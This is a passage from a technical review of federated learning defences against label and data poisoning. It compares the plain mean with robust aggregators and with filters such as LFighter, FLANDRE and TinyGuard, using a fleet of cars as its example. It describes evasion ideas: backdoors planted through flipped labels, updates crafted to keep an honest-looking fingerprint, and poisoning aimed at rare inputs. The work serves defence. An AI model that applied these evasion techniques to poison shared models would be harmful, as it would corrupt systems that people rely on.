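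Plain data poisoning is a milder threat, and a vote may be enough to contain it. Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, had three participants train detectors of network attacks. Each contributed 100 decision trees, and the joint model took a majority vote of all 300, which is the same as a median for a yes-or-no question. One participant flipped up to 60 per cent of its labels. The joint model's accuracy stayed between 99.94 and 99.96 per cent, because the 200 trees from honest participants outvoted the 100 poisoned ones, while the poisoned participant's own model fell to 84.3 per cent. Muallem and colleagues suggest using that fall to identify the culprit, but to measure it the server would need a shared set of correctly labelled examples, which is again trusted data. They ran the experiment only once and did not test Krum or the median. The 84.3 per cent figure is also puzzling,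 because a model trained on mostly reversed labels should be wrong more often than right.

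## When a plain average withstands poisoned labels

Robust rules are designed for participants that can send anything, but a car whose only fault is wrong labels is much more limited in what it can send. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the plain mean can have a smaller error than the robust rules against such cars if the honest participants' data differ enough. They assume that poisoned participants follow the protocol and hold genuine inputs, though any share of their labels may be wrong. This would be a convenient result for a carmaker, because the mean meets all four conditions and has no downside when nobody attacks.

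### Two distances

The argument compares two bounds. Lᵢ and L_H are as before, and L̃ⱼ is the error of poisoned participant j, computed with its wrong labels. For every model w,

‖∇Lᵢ(w) − ∇L_H(w)‖ ≤ ξ for every honest i

‖∇L̃ⱼ(w) − ∇L_H(w)‖ ≤ A for every poisoned j

The heterogeneity bound ξ resembles the earlier G, but it applies to the most unusual honest participant rather than the average one. The disturbance bound A limits how far a poisoned gradient can be from the honest mean, and no finite A holds for a Byzantine participant.

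A wrong label can change the gradient by only a limited amount in softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer that turns weighted sums of the inputs into class probabilities. For an input x with label y, the gradient for the weights of class k is (pₖ − 1)x if k = y and pₖx otherwise, where pₖ is the model's probability for class k. The label only affects which class has the −1, so changing it moves the gradient by √2‖x‖.

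For inputs that are never negative, such as pixel values, Peng and colleagues prove that A ≤ 2√K·m, where K is the number of classes and m is the greatest length of any participant's average input. They also show that ξ is of the same order as m if each honest participant holds one class that no other honest participant has. But with nine honest participants and ten classes, the proofs give only A ≤ 6.3m and ξ ≥ 0.8m, so A could still be nearly eight times ξ. In the experiments, A and ξ were close.

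### How far the poison moves the average

Let gᵢ be the honest gradients, ḡ their mean and g̃ⱼ the poisoned gradients. If f of n participants are poisoned, their share is δ = f/n. The honest participants' differences from ḡ add up to zero, so

(mean of all n gradients) − ḡ = (1/n) Σⱼ (g̃ⱼ − ḡ), where the sum runs over the f poisoned participants

Each of the f terms has length at most A, so the mean moves by at most δA, a bound that does not depend on heterogeneity.

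A robust rule instead guarantees that its output lies within ρξ of ḡ, where ρ depends on the rule and on δ. No rule can have a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ) when δ is at most a third, because it cannot distinguish an unusual honest participant from a poisoned one.

With δ = 0.1 and A = 3ξ, the mean moves by at most 0.3ξ, while the best possible robust rule could guarantee 0.125ξ. The bounds proven for actual rules are weaker. FABA, which removes the update furthest from the current mean and repeats this f times, has a bound of 0.29ξ. The bound is 1.13ξ for the trimmed mean with nine honest participants and 1.55ξ for centred clipping. The mean's guarantee is better than those two and roughly equal to FABA's. It would beat every possible robust rule only if A < ξ/(1 − 2δ), which is 1.25ξ here.

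These are worst cases, but an example shows what can happen in practice. Nine honest cars each send a value for one parameter. Eight send 0, and the only car that has driven in snow sends 9, so the correct mean is 1 and ξ is 8. A tenth car has poisoned labels.

| Poisoned car sends | Distance from honest mean | Mean | Median or trimmed mean | FABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 8 (A = ξ) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
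| −23 | 24 (A = 3ξ) | −1.4 | 0 | 1 |

When the poisoned value is −7, the mean comes closest to 1, because the median ignores the snow and FABA removes the snow car instead of the poisoned one. When it is −23, FABA removes the poisoned car and returns exactly 1, while the mean is furthest from 1. Filters work well when the poison stands out from the spread of honest values. When it doesn't, averaging it with the honest values can be safer than trying to find and remove it.

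### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems describe training in which every participant sends a momentum average of single-example gradients in each of T rounds. Let σ² bound the variance of those gradients, let L be the smoothness constant, and let F₀ be the gap between the starting error and the lowest possible error. With a suitable step size, Theorem 7 states that a robust rule with δ < ½ achieves

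(1/T) Σₜ E‖∇L_H(wₜ)‖² = O( ρ²ξ² + √[(LF₀ + ρ²σ²)(ρ² + 1)σ² / T] + [LF₀ + (ρ² + 1)σ² + ρ²ξ²] / T )

Theorem 8 gives the same expression for the mean, with δ in place of ρ and A in place of ξ. More training removes everything except the first term, which is ρ²ξ² for a robust rule and δ²A² for the mean. The full versions multiply both by 15. Theorem 8 holds for any δ below 1, so the mean's breakdown point of zero doesn't apply to this weaker attack. The bounded error can still be large, since the model will mostly learn wrong labels if nine cars in ten have them.

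Theorem 9 is a lower bound. For any algorithm whose output does not depend on which participants are the honest ones, there are cases in which

(1/T) Σₜ E‖∇L_H(wₜ)‖² = Ω( δ² min{A², ξ²} )

The proof again uses two fleets that the server cannot tell apart. Their true gradients differ by δ·min{A, ξ} at every model, so any model the algorithm produces is off by at least half that amount for one of the fleets.

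If A is no larger than ξ, the mean's error matches this bound up to a constant, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. When A and ξ are of the same order, the permanent error, ignoring constants, is δ²ξ² for the mean, δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² for the trimmed mean, δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² for FABA and δξ² for centred clipping. With a tenth of participants poisoned, the extra factor is only 1.6 for the trimmed mean and 2.0 for FABA, which the missing constants could easily outweigh. At three tenths, the factors are 6.3 and 100. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its theory, which gives the mean a clear advantage over these two rules only when many participants are poisoned.

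### Where the order reverses

Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression and a small two-layer network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with ten participants, one of them poisoned. The poisoned participant replaced each label b with 9 − b or, in a stronger attack, with the least likely label under the current model. They compared the mean with the trimmed mean, centred clipping, FABA and LFighter, which clusters the updates and discards the suspicious cluster.

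When all participants had the same mix of data, the mean was visibly the worst rule for softmax regression. When each participant held a single class, the mean was the best rule for all three models, though its accuracy was still lower than without an attack. It mostly remained the best with two or three poisoned participants.

The most detailed results are for the two-layer network. The parameter β controls how the digits are spread among participants. Smaller values make the split more uneven, and at β = 0.01 nearly all examples of a digit tend to go to one participant. The table gives the accuracy when the poisoned participant flipped all its labels, and the last row gives the accuracy without an attack.

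| Data | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 94.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| β = 0.1 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| β = 0.05 | 85.7% | 89.5% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 81.1% |
| β = 0.03 | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 75.1% |
| β = 0.01 | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |
| β = 0.01, no labels flipped | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |

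When the poisoned participant flips all its labels, the mean leads only at β = 0.01, and at β = 0.1 it is 11 points behind FABA and LFighter. With weaker attacks, the mean takes the lead on more even data, at β = 0.03 when the participant flips 80 per cent of its labels, 0.05 for 60 per cent, 0.1 for 40 per cent and 1 for 20 per cent. As in the snow example, FABA can do better against the stronger attack. At β = 0.1, its accuracy is 90.0 per cent when 60 per cent of the participant's labels are wrong and 94.3 per cent when all of them are, because the fully poisoned update is easier to spot.

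The last two rows show that at β = 0.01 the attack lowers the mean's accuracy by 9.5 points, slightly more than it lowers that of any other rule. The mean is still more accurate because the robust rules had already lost between 3 and 14 points before anyone flipped a label. Each figure is a single accuracy with no measure of spread, so the small differences at β = 1 mean little. None of the data come from driving. Cars in one fleet surely differ in the weather and roads they encounter, but hardly any car would see only one kind of traffic sign, so a fleet may well fall in the range where filters do better.

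### A few bad devices among thousands

An earlier defence of the mean relied on numbers. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, pointed out that many experiments let the attacker control a quarter of all participants. For Google's keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. They consider 0.1 per cent a realistic limit for poisoned data and 0.01 per cent for devices that an attacker has broken into and can make send any update. With plain averaging, they measured these accuracies:

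| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% with poisoned data | 0.01% sending manipulated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that the plain mean is highly robust in practice. That is fair for poisoned data, but hard to say of manipulated updates, which lowered FEMNIST accuracy by ten points with a tenth as many bad devices. The comparison fits the bound δA, because a tiny δ keeps the displacement small only if A is limited too. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain the limit with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. A hacked device can report a gradient of 50, which no training example could produce.

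Their data attack grows stronger with more flipped examples, because these produce a longer update. Capping the number of examples each device may contribute was therefore highly effective against it. A cap meets all four conditions and takes little effort to apply, although a Byzantine device could ignore it. With robust rules, even 1 per cent of bad devices lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point in most settings.

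It is uncertain whether the share of cars sending poisoned data would stay below 0.1 per cent of a fleet. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone who compromised a double-digit percentage of participants would probably be an insider who could also take over the server. However, shared software or doctored road signs could affect many cars at once.

### If poisoned data can be anything

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that defending against Byzantine participants is not overkill, even if the real threat is bad data. They prove that with f participants whose data are entirely poisoned, no first-order method can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)·G²/μ, where G and μ have the same roles as in the previous section's lower bound (with B = 0).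 They then show that the trimmed mean with momentum achieves this order even against Byzantine participants. So defending against the stronger attacker increases the error that remains after long training by at most a constant factor.

Farhadkhani and colleagues let a poisoned participant's data follow any distribution, while Peng and colleagues allow only the labels to change. In softmax regression the gradient is proportional to the input, so an input a thousand times too large gives a gradient a thousand times too large, and the mean has no protection against it. Which paper applies to a car depends on whether something limits its inputs. Camera pixels have a maximum value, but a number in a message from another vehicle may not unless the software checks its range.

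Farhadkhani and colleagues also cover the doctored sign, where many cars hold a few bad examples each. If b of every participant's m examples may be corrupt, the error is of the order

(f/n)·G²/μ + (b/m)·σ²/μ

The second term depends on the variation among one car's examples (σ²), but not on the differences between cars. When the cars in a fleet differ greatly, the same amount of poison therefore does more harm if concentrated in a few of them.

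Models with equal training error can perform differently on new data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model's error on any example can change when one honest training example is replaced. A large change means that the model may do worse on unseen data than in training. For convex losses and a robust rule that is optimal for training error, f poisoned participants out of n add a term of order f/(n − f) to this change. Byzantine participants add a term of order at least √(f/(n − 2f)) once they make up a third or more of the total. With 40 bad participants out of 100, the two terms are 0.67 and 1.41, ignoring constants. A Byzantine participant can watch the other updates and change its behaviour when a single example changes, whereas a poisoned one is limited to its original dataset. Boudou and colleagues have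 no strong lower bound for Byzantine shares below a third, which matter most for a fleet, so the gap there is less certain.

### Deep networks, backdoors and dishonest devices

Softmax regression is the only model for which Peng and colleagues prove that A is finite. When they measured A while training neural networks, it stayed bounded. This is encouraging, but it covers only the models reached during training, and the theorem needs a bound for every w. In a deep network, changing a label still shifts the error signal at the output by only √2, but the layers below multiply that signal by their weights and activations, so A is small only while those stay moderate.

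Both distances also change during training. In a network large enough to fit all honest examples, the honest gradients shrink towards zero, and so do the differences between them. A flipped label still contradicts what the model has learned, so its gradient stays large. Late in training, the poison may therefore stand out even when the data are very uneven. LFighter relies on this growing gap, which a single ξ for the whole of training does not capture.

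The result offers no protection against backdoors. The theorems limit the gradient of the honest participants' error, but that gradient can be almost zero in a model that fails only when a trigger appears. The experiments report accuracy but no attack success rate. An attacker who can change only labels can still plant a backdoor. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) describes a method, FLIP, that chooses wrong labels for clean images so that training on them imitates training on images with a trigger.

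Clean-label poisoning changes the inputs, so it falls outside the attack that Peng and colleagues define. Theorem 8 would still apply if the altered inputs kept the gradients within A and their variance within σ², but it would again limit only the general loss of accuracy.

A label attacker who can observe the training may also do more damage than a fixed swap of b for 9 − b. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) studies an attacker who intercepts the data and picks new flips in every round, within a budget, to turn the gradient as far as possible from its honest direction. The bound on A for softmax regression holds for any choice of labels, but the table above doesn't show how far such an attack could lower accuracy.

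The analysis excludes dishonest devices altogether. In January 2026 the same researchers extended it to learning without a server, where the mean's advantage also depends on which participants communicate with each other. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* that their assumptions fail if participants can manipulate their models or data at will. Limiting the norm of each update to τ would restore a finite bound, because no update could then be more than 2τ from the honest mean and the average would move by at most 2δτ. A Byzantine car could still push as far as this limit allows in every round, though, which a car with a few wrong labels is unlikely to do.

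In a live fleet, ξ and A are as hard to know as f. But before launch, a carmaker could flip the labels in some simulated cars and use its own driving data to compare the mean with a filter.

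## Finding poisoned updates by comparing them with each other

A filter decides which participants to leave out of a round, whereas a robust average treats every update the same way. After filtering, the server can take the plain mean of the remaining updates, so most honest cars keep their full influence. The filters described here use only the updates of the current round. The server reduces each update to a few numbers, uses them to group or score the participants, and drops suspicious updates or gives them less weight. It has to see each update separately, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

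### Clustering the output layer

Label flipping hardly changes most of a large network. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) had one participant train an image classifier with 11 million parameters twice, first honestly and then with cat images relabelled as dogs. The two updates had almost the same length, and their directions differed by only 0.41 degrees. But the angle between them was 115 degrees in the part of the output layer that computes the scores for "cat" and "dog".

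The reason is the error signal at the output. As in softmax regression, this is the model's probability for each class, minus 1 for the labelled class. Suppose a model gives a stop sign probabilities of 0.6 for "stop", 0.3 for "speed limit" and 0.1 for "yield". With the correct label, the signals are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If an attacker has relabelled the sign as a speed limit, they are 0.6, −0.7 and 0.1. The honest participant's signals and the attacker's therefore have opposite signs for "stop" and "speed limit" but are the same for "yield". As training continues, the errors for the other classes shrink, while those for "stop" and "speed limit" stay large.

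LFighter, the filter that Jebreel and colleagues built on this observation, works as follows in each round.

1. The server extracts the output-layer gradients from every update.
2. It adds up their lengths for each class over all participants. The two classes with the largest totals are the suspected source and target of the flipping.
3. It splits the participants into two clusters according to their gradients for those two classes, using k-means (which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle).
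4. It gives each cluster the score below, drops the cluster with the lower score and averages the other.

score = (share of participants in the cluster) × (mean, over its members, of the largest angle to another member)

A small or tightly packed cluster therefore counts as suspicious. If 14 honest cars have a mean largest angle of 80 degrees and six attackers have one of 30 degrees, their scores are 0.7 × 80 = 56 and 0.3 × 30 = 9, so the attackers, who have the lower score, are removed.

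LFighter meets all four conditions and needs no threshold or estimate of the number of attackers, but the server has to know roughly how the data are spread across the participants. If each participant holds only one class, two clusters are too few, and LFighter switches to HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds the number of clusters itself. When two clusters point to the same class, the server drops the smaller one. It also drops every participant that fits into no cluster, to catch lone attackers. This would also exclude an honest car that is the only one to have seen a certain kind of sign.

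Jebreel and colleagues tested attacker shares of up to 50 per cent. On evenly spread MNIST data, the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum also withstood the attack up to 40 per cent. But with the larger model on CIFAR-10, rules that used whole updates got worse as the share of attackers grew, while LFighter removed all the attackers even at 50 per cent. On the large models, LFighter took less computing time than the median or the trimmed mean.

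In step 4, the server always drops one of the two clusters, even when nobody is attacking. This did little harm when honest participants were interchangeable, but it may explain why LFighter performed worse than the plain mean in Peng and colleagues' most uneven test without flipped labels.

### Training data that already contain attacks

Most experiments on filters start with clean data and then add an attack. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (Kamiguchi and Nishio, 2026) studies a task in which the training data contains unlabelled anomalies from the start. The participants are gateways, which pass on the internet traffic of cameras, sensors and other small devices. Together they learn what normal traffic looks like, so that they can raise an alarm when traffic deviates from it. Some of the devices are already infected with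 malware, so their gateways follow the protocol but learn from malicious traffic as if it were normal.

The shared model is a Deep SVDD, a neural network φ that turns each traffic record x into a point. Training tries to fit the points into a small sphere with centre c and radius R:

minimise R² + (1 / νm) Σ max(0, ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R²) + a penalty on large weights

The sum runs over a gateway's m records, and ν sets the penalty for leaving a record outside the sphere. The trained model treats any record outside the sphere as an anomaly. If the training data contains malware traffic, the sphere grows to include it, and the model later misses that traffic.

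The method, called FLANDRE, starts with some warm-up rounds of ordinary federated averaging. Most gateways have only normal traffic, so the shared model comes to reflect them, and the models from infected gateways end up further away from it. After the warm-up, the server measures how far each gateway's model has moved from the previous shared model:

dᵢ = ‖wᵢ(t) − w(t−1)‖

It then assumes that these distances come from two overlapping bell curves, one for each group of gateways. Curve k has a mean μₖ, a variance σₖ² and a share πₖ of the gateways. The server estimates them by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps until the values settle. In the first step it computes the probability that gateway i belongs to group k, where N is the height of the bell curve at dᵢ:

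qᵢₖ = πₖ N(dᵢ; μₖ, σₖ²) / Σₗ πₗ N(dᵢ; μₗ, σₗ²)

In the second step it uses these probabilities as weights to update the curves:

πₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢₖ

μₖ = Σᵢ qᵢₖ dᵢ / Σᵢ qᵢₖ

σₖ² = Σᵢ qᵢₖ dᵢ² / Σᵢ qᵢₖ − μₖ²

Each gateway joins the group for which its probability is higher. The server drops the group with the larger average distance and averages the updates from the other group, weighting each gateway by its number of records.

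The server thus calculates the threshold from the distances themselves. Suppose the near group makes up 80 per cent of the gateways, with a mean distance of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the far group has a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A gateway at a distance of about 1.7 is equally likely to belong to either group, and the server drops every gateway beyond that. FLANDRE meets all four conditions, and the operator chooses only the length of the warm-up. Kamiguchi and Nishio say the method is not sensitive to this choice.

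They simulated 100 gateways on three public datasets of network traffic. A tenth of all training records were malicious, and these made up half of the records at the infected gateways, so 20 gateways were infected. The table gives the F1 score for detecting malicious traffic, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall the share of malicious records that raise an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

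| Training | ToN_IoT | NF-UQ-NIDS | IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, clean data | 0.973 | 0.831 | 0.876 |
| Central, contaminated data | 0.925 | 0.797 | 0.590 |
| Central, with a method made for contaminated data (LOE-S) | 0.916 | 0.742 | 0.586 |
| Federated, no filter | 0.948 | 0.779 | 0.630 |
| FLANDRE | 0.969 | 0.838 | 0.823 |
| FLANDRE, using the radius R instead of the distance | 0.968 | 0.801 | 0.790 |

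Kamiguchi and Nishio expected federated learning alone to suppress some of the malware, because it tends to underrepresent minorities in the data. The results in the fourth row support this only modestly. Federated training without a filter beat central training on two datasets but did slightly worse on the third. Most of the gain comes from filtering out gateways, which raised the score on IDS2018 by 0.193, compared with 0.040 for federated training alone.

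The scores are somewhat optimistic because each is the mean over 20 runs of the best value reached during training, and finding the best moment to stop requires labelled test data. This probably matters little for FLANDRE, whose score rose quickly and then stayed level, but some of the other methods peaked and then fell sharply.

The method also needs little computation and communication. The models had only 5,000 to 7,000 parameters, and each gateway sent and received 4 to 6 megabytes over 100 rounds. The whole simulation took about 15 minutes on a 16-core server. For a larger model, computing the distances takes dn operations, no more than computing the mean, and fitting two curves to 100 numbers is trivial. The variant in the last row needs even less communication, because a gateway can report its radius R before it sends its model, and the server need not collect models that it will drop.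 But the radius separated infected from healthy gateways less reliably on two of the datasets, and a Byzantine gateway could falsely report a small radius.

How well this would carry over to cars depends mainly on how much their normal data differ. In the experiments, all gateways drew their normal traffic from a common pool, so malware was the only systematic difference between them. Kamiguchi and Nishio leave gateways with different normal traffic to future work. A car that has learned in snow also moves the model a long way, and dᵢ measures only how far the model moved, not in which direction. Kamiguchi and Nishio also did not test a fleet without infections. The server always fits two curves, so with only honest cars it would be likely to drop those that had learned the most. Such a fleet could plausibly occur, as the paper cites a Nokia report that puts infections in home networks at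 2 per cent a month, a tenth of the share in the main experiment.

### Statistical fingerprints

A single distance is a crude summary of an update. In February 2026, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour (2026), in *TinyGuard*, proposed a longer list of features, which they call a fingerprint. It contains the following numbers for each update:

- three measures of size: the ordinary length, the sum of the absolute values, and the largest absolute value
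- each layer's share of the length
- the mean, variance and skewness (lopsidedness) of the values
- the share of values that are almost zero
- the share of the total size that comes from the few largest values

The server takes the median of every feature and computes the distance sᵢ of each fingerprint from this typical one. It then expresses the distance in units of the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of |sᵢ − median(s)|:

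zᵢ = (sᵢ − median(s)) / MAD(s)

It excludes participant i if zᵢ > median(z) + λ · MAD(z) and averages the rest. Since z always has a median of 0 and a MAD of 1, the threshold is always λ. Mahdavi and colleagues recommend a λ between 2.5 and 3.5. If the distances of honest cars followed a bell curve, λ = 2.5 would exclude between four and five of every 100 honest cars in each round, with or without an attacker. TinyGuard meets all four conditions. The computation it needs grows with dn, as for the coordinate-wise median, and the researchers report that it nearly halved the total training time compared with established defences.

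With ten of 50 participants bad, TinyGuard's accuracy on MNIST was between 95.3 and 97.7 per cent, depending on the attack. The trimmed mean reached 94.9 to 96.4 per cent and Krum 68.6 to 93.3. In a larger test, participants adapted a 22-million-parameter image model to Fashion-MNIST by training only 1 per cent of its parameters. TinyGuard scored 67.8 to 72.2 per cent and the trimmed mean 68.5 to 71.6. TinyGuard is about as accurate as the older trimmed mean, so the reason to use it is its speed.

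The accuracy results for sign reversal are hard to reconcile. In the main MNIST test, accuracy was 95.3 per cent when the bad participants reversed the signs of their updates. It was 67.8 per cent in a later series with the same dataset, attack, number of participants and share of attackers, and the paper does not explain the gap. This attack may be hard to detect because reversing every sign changes only two of the features, the mean and the skewness. The published formula doesn't rescale the features, so the large values of the size measures can outweigh those two. Mahdavi and colleagues also report a detection precision of about 0.80 in every setting, which they take as a sign of stability. But 80 per cent of the participants were honest, so a detector that flagged nobody would also judge 80 per cent of them correctly. The paper doesn't give the share of attackers that TinyGuard caught.

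The researchers also tested an attacker who knows the defence and searches for an update that has an honest fingerprint but points in a harmful direction. When the search prioritised the fingerprint, alignment with the harmful direction (a cosine, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.33 to 0.07. They conclude that being both stealthy and effective is mathematically impossible, but this is too strong because none of the fingerprint's features depends on the order of the values within a layer. For example, the honest update (0.3, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2) has an alignment of −0.94 with the harmful direction (−1, 1, −1, 1). Rearranged as (−0.2, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2), the same four numbers have an alignment of +0.94 and exactly the same fingerprint.

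### Reconstruction error

The server can have a neural network learn the features instead of choosing them by hand. An autoencoder compresses its input x, here a participant's update, through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct it as x̂. It learns to reconstruct inputs similar to those it trained on, so a large reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² indicates an unusual update.

In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) trained such a detector on a random sample of the parameters. In each round, the server drops every participant whose error is above that round's mean. With 20 to 50 attackers among 100 participants, the F1 score for recognising them was between 0.97 and 1.00 when they added noise or reversed signs, and between 0.87 and 1.00 for backdoors. However, the detector has to be trained on honest updates, which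 Li and colleagues produced by training on a public dataset at the server. This breaks the condition of no trusted data. The threshold is also strict, because some participants are above the mean in any round. If all participants are honest and their errors are spread evenly around the mean, the server drops half of them. Li and colleagues report a negligible loss of accuracy in that situation, presumably because the remaining half had learned much the same things.

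A design by Huang (2025), in *Anomaly Detection and Attack Mitigation in Federated Learning*, does without the public dataset and meets all four conditions.

1. The server trains an autoencoder on all the updates it receives, good and bad.
2. It keeps the half with the smallest errors and treats them as clean, on the assumption that fewer than half of the participants are malicious.
3. It trains another autoencoder on this half, with the values in the middle layer limited to a fixed range so that extreme updates have less effect.
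4. In later rounds it excludes every participant whose error exceeds μ + 2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors in the clean half.

Huang reports that on unevenly distributed MNIST data, under sign-flipping and added noise, the method kept accuracy comparable to that of an attack-free run. But a limit of two standard deviations can exclude many honest participants, because it is calculated from the half with the smallest errors, which has a low mean and a small spread. If everyone is honest, the errors follow a bell curve and the new autoencoder leaves them roughly unchanged, 34 per cent of participants exceed the limit. If instead 30 per cent are attackers, all with larger errors than the honest participants, 17 per cent of the honest ones exceed it. The filter would therefore exclude more honest cars when there are fewer attackers.

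Other designs change the autoencoder's input or how the server handles updates with large errors. *FedNIA* (2025) applies the autoencoder to activation patterns, which show how strongly the neurons in each participant's model respond, and sets the threshold from the mean and spread of all participants' errors. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) splits the errors into two groups with k-means, as LFighter does with gradients. The server then replaces the updates in the group with larger errors with their reconstructions instead of dropping them, which removes small disguised changes. An unusual honest car would therefore keep some influence, though the reconstruction would make its update more like the common ones.

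| Method | What the server compares | Whom it excludes | Extra work at the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFighter | output-layer gradients for two classes | the cluster with the lower score | clustering n short lists of numbers |
| FLANDRE | distance from the previous shared model | the group further away | n distances and two fitted curves |
| TinyGuard | fingerprint of each update | anyone more than λ MADs above the median distance | one pass over every update |
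| Huang's autoencoders | reconstruction error of each update | anyone above μ + 2σ of the better half | training two more networks |

### When honest cars are not the larger or closer group

All these methods assume that honest updates form the larger group, the more coherent one, or both. When this is false, the result depends on the method. In TinyGuard, a coordinated majority of attackers determines the median fingerprint, and the honest cars become the outliers. In Huang's method, the "clean" half would contain mostly attackers. In FLANDRE, a majority of attackers gradually pulls the shared model towards itself until the honest models are the distant ones. Kamiguchi and Nishio raised the share of malicious records to 40 per cent, with 80 per cent of the gateways infected. They describe their method as robust mainly while the share of malicious records stays below half.

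LFighter can sometimes work even when most participants are attackers, because it relies on attackers' updates resembling one another more than honest participants' updates do. If 12 of 20 cars are attackers with a mean largest angle of 30 degrees, and the eight honest cars have a mean largest angle of 80 degrees, the attackers' cluster scores 0.6 × 30 = 18 and the honest cluster scores 0.4 × 80 = 32. The server drops the cluster with the lower score, so it still removes the attackers. If the attackers vary their updates until their angle is also 80 degrees, they score 0.6 × 80 = 48 and the server drops the honest cars instead.

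Honest updates can also look alike, so treating similarity as suspicious can fail. FoolsGold, an older defence, gives less weight to participants whose updates are similar. In Jebreel and colleagues' tests on MNIST data spread evenly across participants, the honest updates were so similar that FoolsGold penalised them, and the attack succeeded almost every time. FoolsGold worked well on the more varied CIFAR-10 images when they were spread evenly, but failed when they were spread unevenly.

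Heterogeneous data creates the opposite problem for filters that look for outliers, because honest cars' updates differ more from each other and the attackers' updates no longer stand out. As Mahdavi and colleagues made the data more heterogeneous, TinyGuard's accuracy under attack fell from 67.8 to 30.6 per cent. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of learning from heterogeneous data. That may be right, but they don't report accuracy on the same data without an attack.

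### Five poisoned cars and ten unusual ones

Among the honest cars in a fleet, those with rare data are the most likely to be mistaken for attackers. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, five are poisoned, ten drive in unusual conditions such as deep snow, and 85 are ordinary. A filter flags 80 per cent of the poisoned cars, 40 per cent of the unusual ones and 2 per cent of the ordinary ones.

| Group | Cars | Flagged | Remaining |
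|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Unusual | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Ordinary | 85 | 1.7 | 83.3 |
| Total | 100 | 9.7 | 90.3 |

The filter cuts the share of poisoned cars from 5 to 1.1 per cent, but only four of the roughly ten cars it flags are poisoned. The fleet also loses 40 per cent of its snow data, compared with 2 per cent of its ordinary data. Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, conceals these problems. The filter judges 93.3 of the 100 cars correctly, while a filter that flagged nobody would judge 95 correctly. If no car is poisoned and 90 are ordinary, the filter still flags about six, four of them from the snow.

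The harm depends on whether the same cars are flagged each time. If the flagged cars vary at random, each unusual car takes part in 60 per cent of the rounds and the model learns about snow more slowly. If the filter always flags the same four, perhaps because they are the only ones in the far north, the model never learns from their data. This could get worse if the server keeps scores over many rounds, since an honest car with unusual data looks suspicious every time.

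Few papers measure accuracy on rare cases directly, because most report only the average over all classes. The best evidence comes from a test by Jebreel and colleagues in which each of 100 participants held examples of only one digit, and ten of them held sevens. They measured how much accuracy on sevens varied during training by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. With no attacker, the result was 0.27 for the plain mean, 0.29 for LFighter and 2.50 for the median, which means that accuracy on sevens under the median was close to zero in most rounds. When 30 per cent of the participants with sevens relabelled them as ones, the model trained with Multi-Krum never recognised a seven in any round, although the one trained with the plain mean still did. Sevens were no rarer than the other digits in this test, unlike the neglected digits in Karimireddy and colleagues' tests, so examples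 that only one or two participants hold would probably fare worse.

LFighter did well there because it compares suspected attackers only with participants that hold the target class, and it excluded no honest participants. This result depended on at least two participants holding each digit, since LFighter treats a participant without a similar neighbour as an attacker.

Rare inputs are also a good place for a backdoor. If an attacker relabels ordinary stop signs, dozens of honest cars send conflicting updates, and LFighter detects the conflict. If the attacker relabels only stop signs half covered in snow, there is little conflict to detect because few honest cars have such images. The attacker's update also resembles the honest updates trained on snow data. Suppose the filter therefore flags the five poisoned cars at the same rate as the ten unusual honest ones, 40 per cent. It then removes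 two of the five and four of the ten. Poisoned cars still make up a third of those with snow data, so the fleet has lost honest examples without gaining any protection against the backdoor.

Few studies have tested this case. Jebreel and colleagues and Mahdavi and colleagues both leave backdoors to future work, and Huang tested only sign-flipping and noise. Li and colleagues did test backdoors, including one triggered by adding the phrase "I ate a sandwich" to tweets. On two of their three datasets, detection scores were lower for backdoors (0.87 and 0.93) than for cruder attacks (0.97 to 1.00). The attackers in their tests also altered their updates to survive the averaging, which may have made them easier to detect than a car that only trains on poisoned data.

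### Checking a suspect before excluding it

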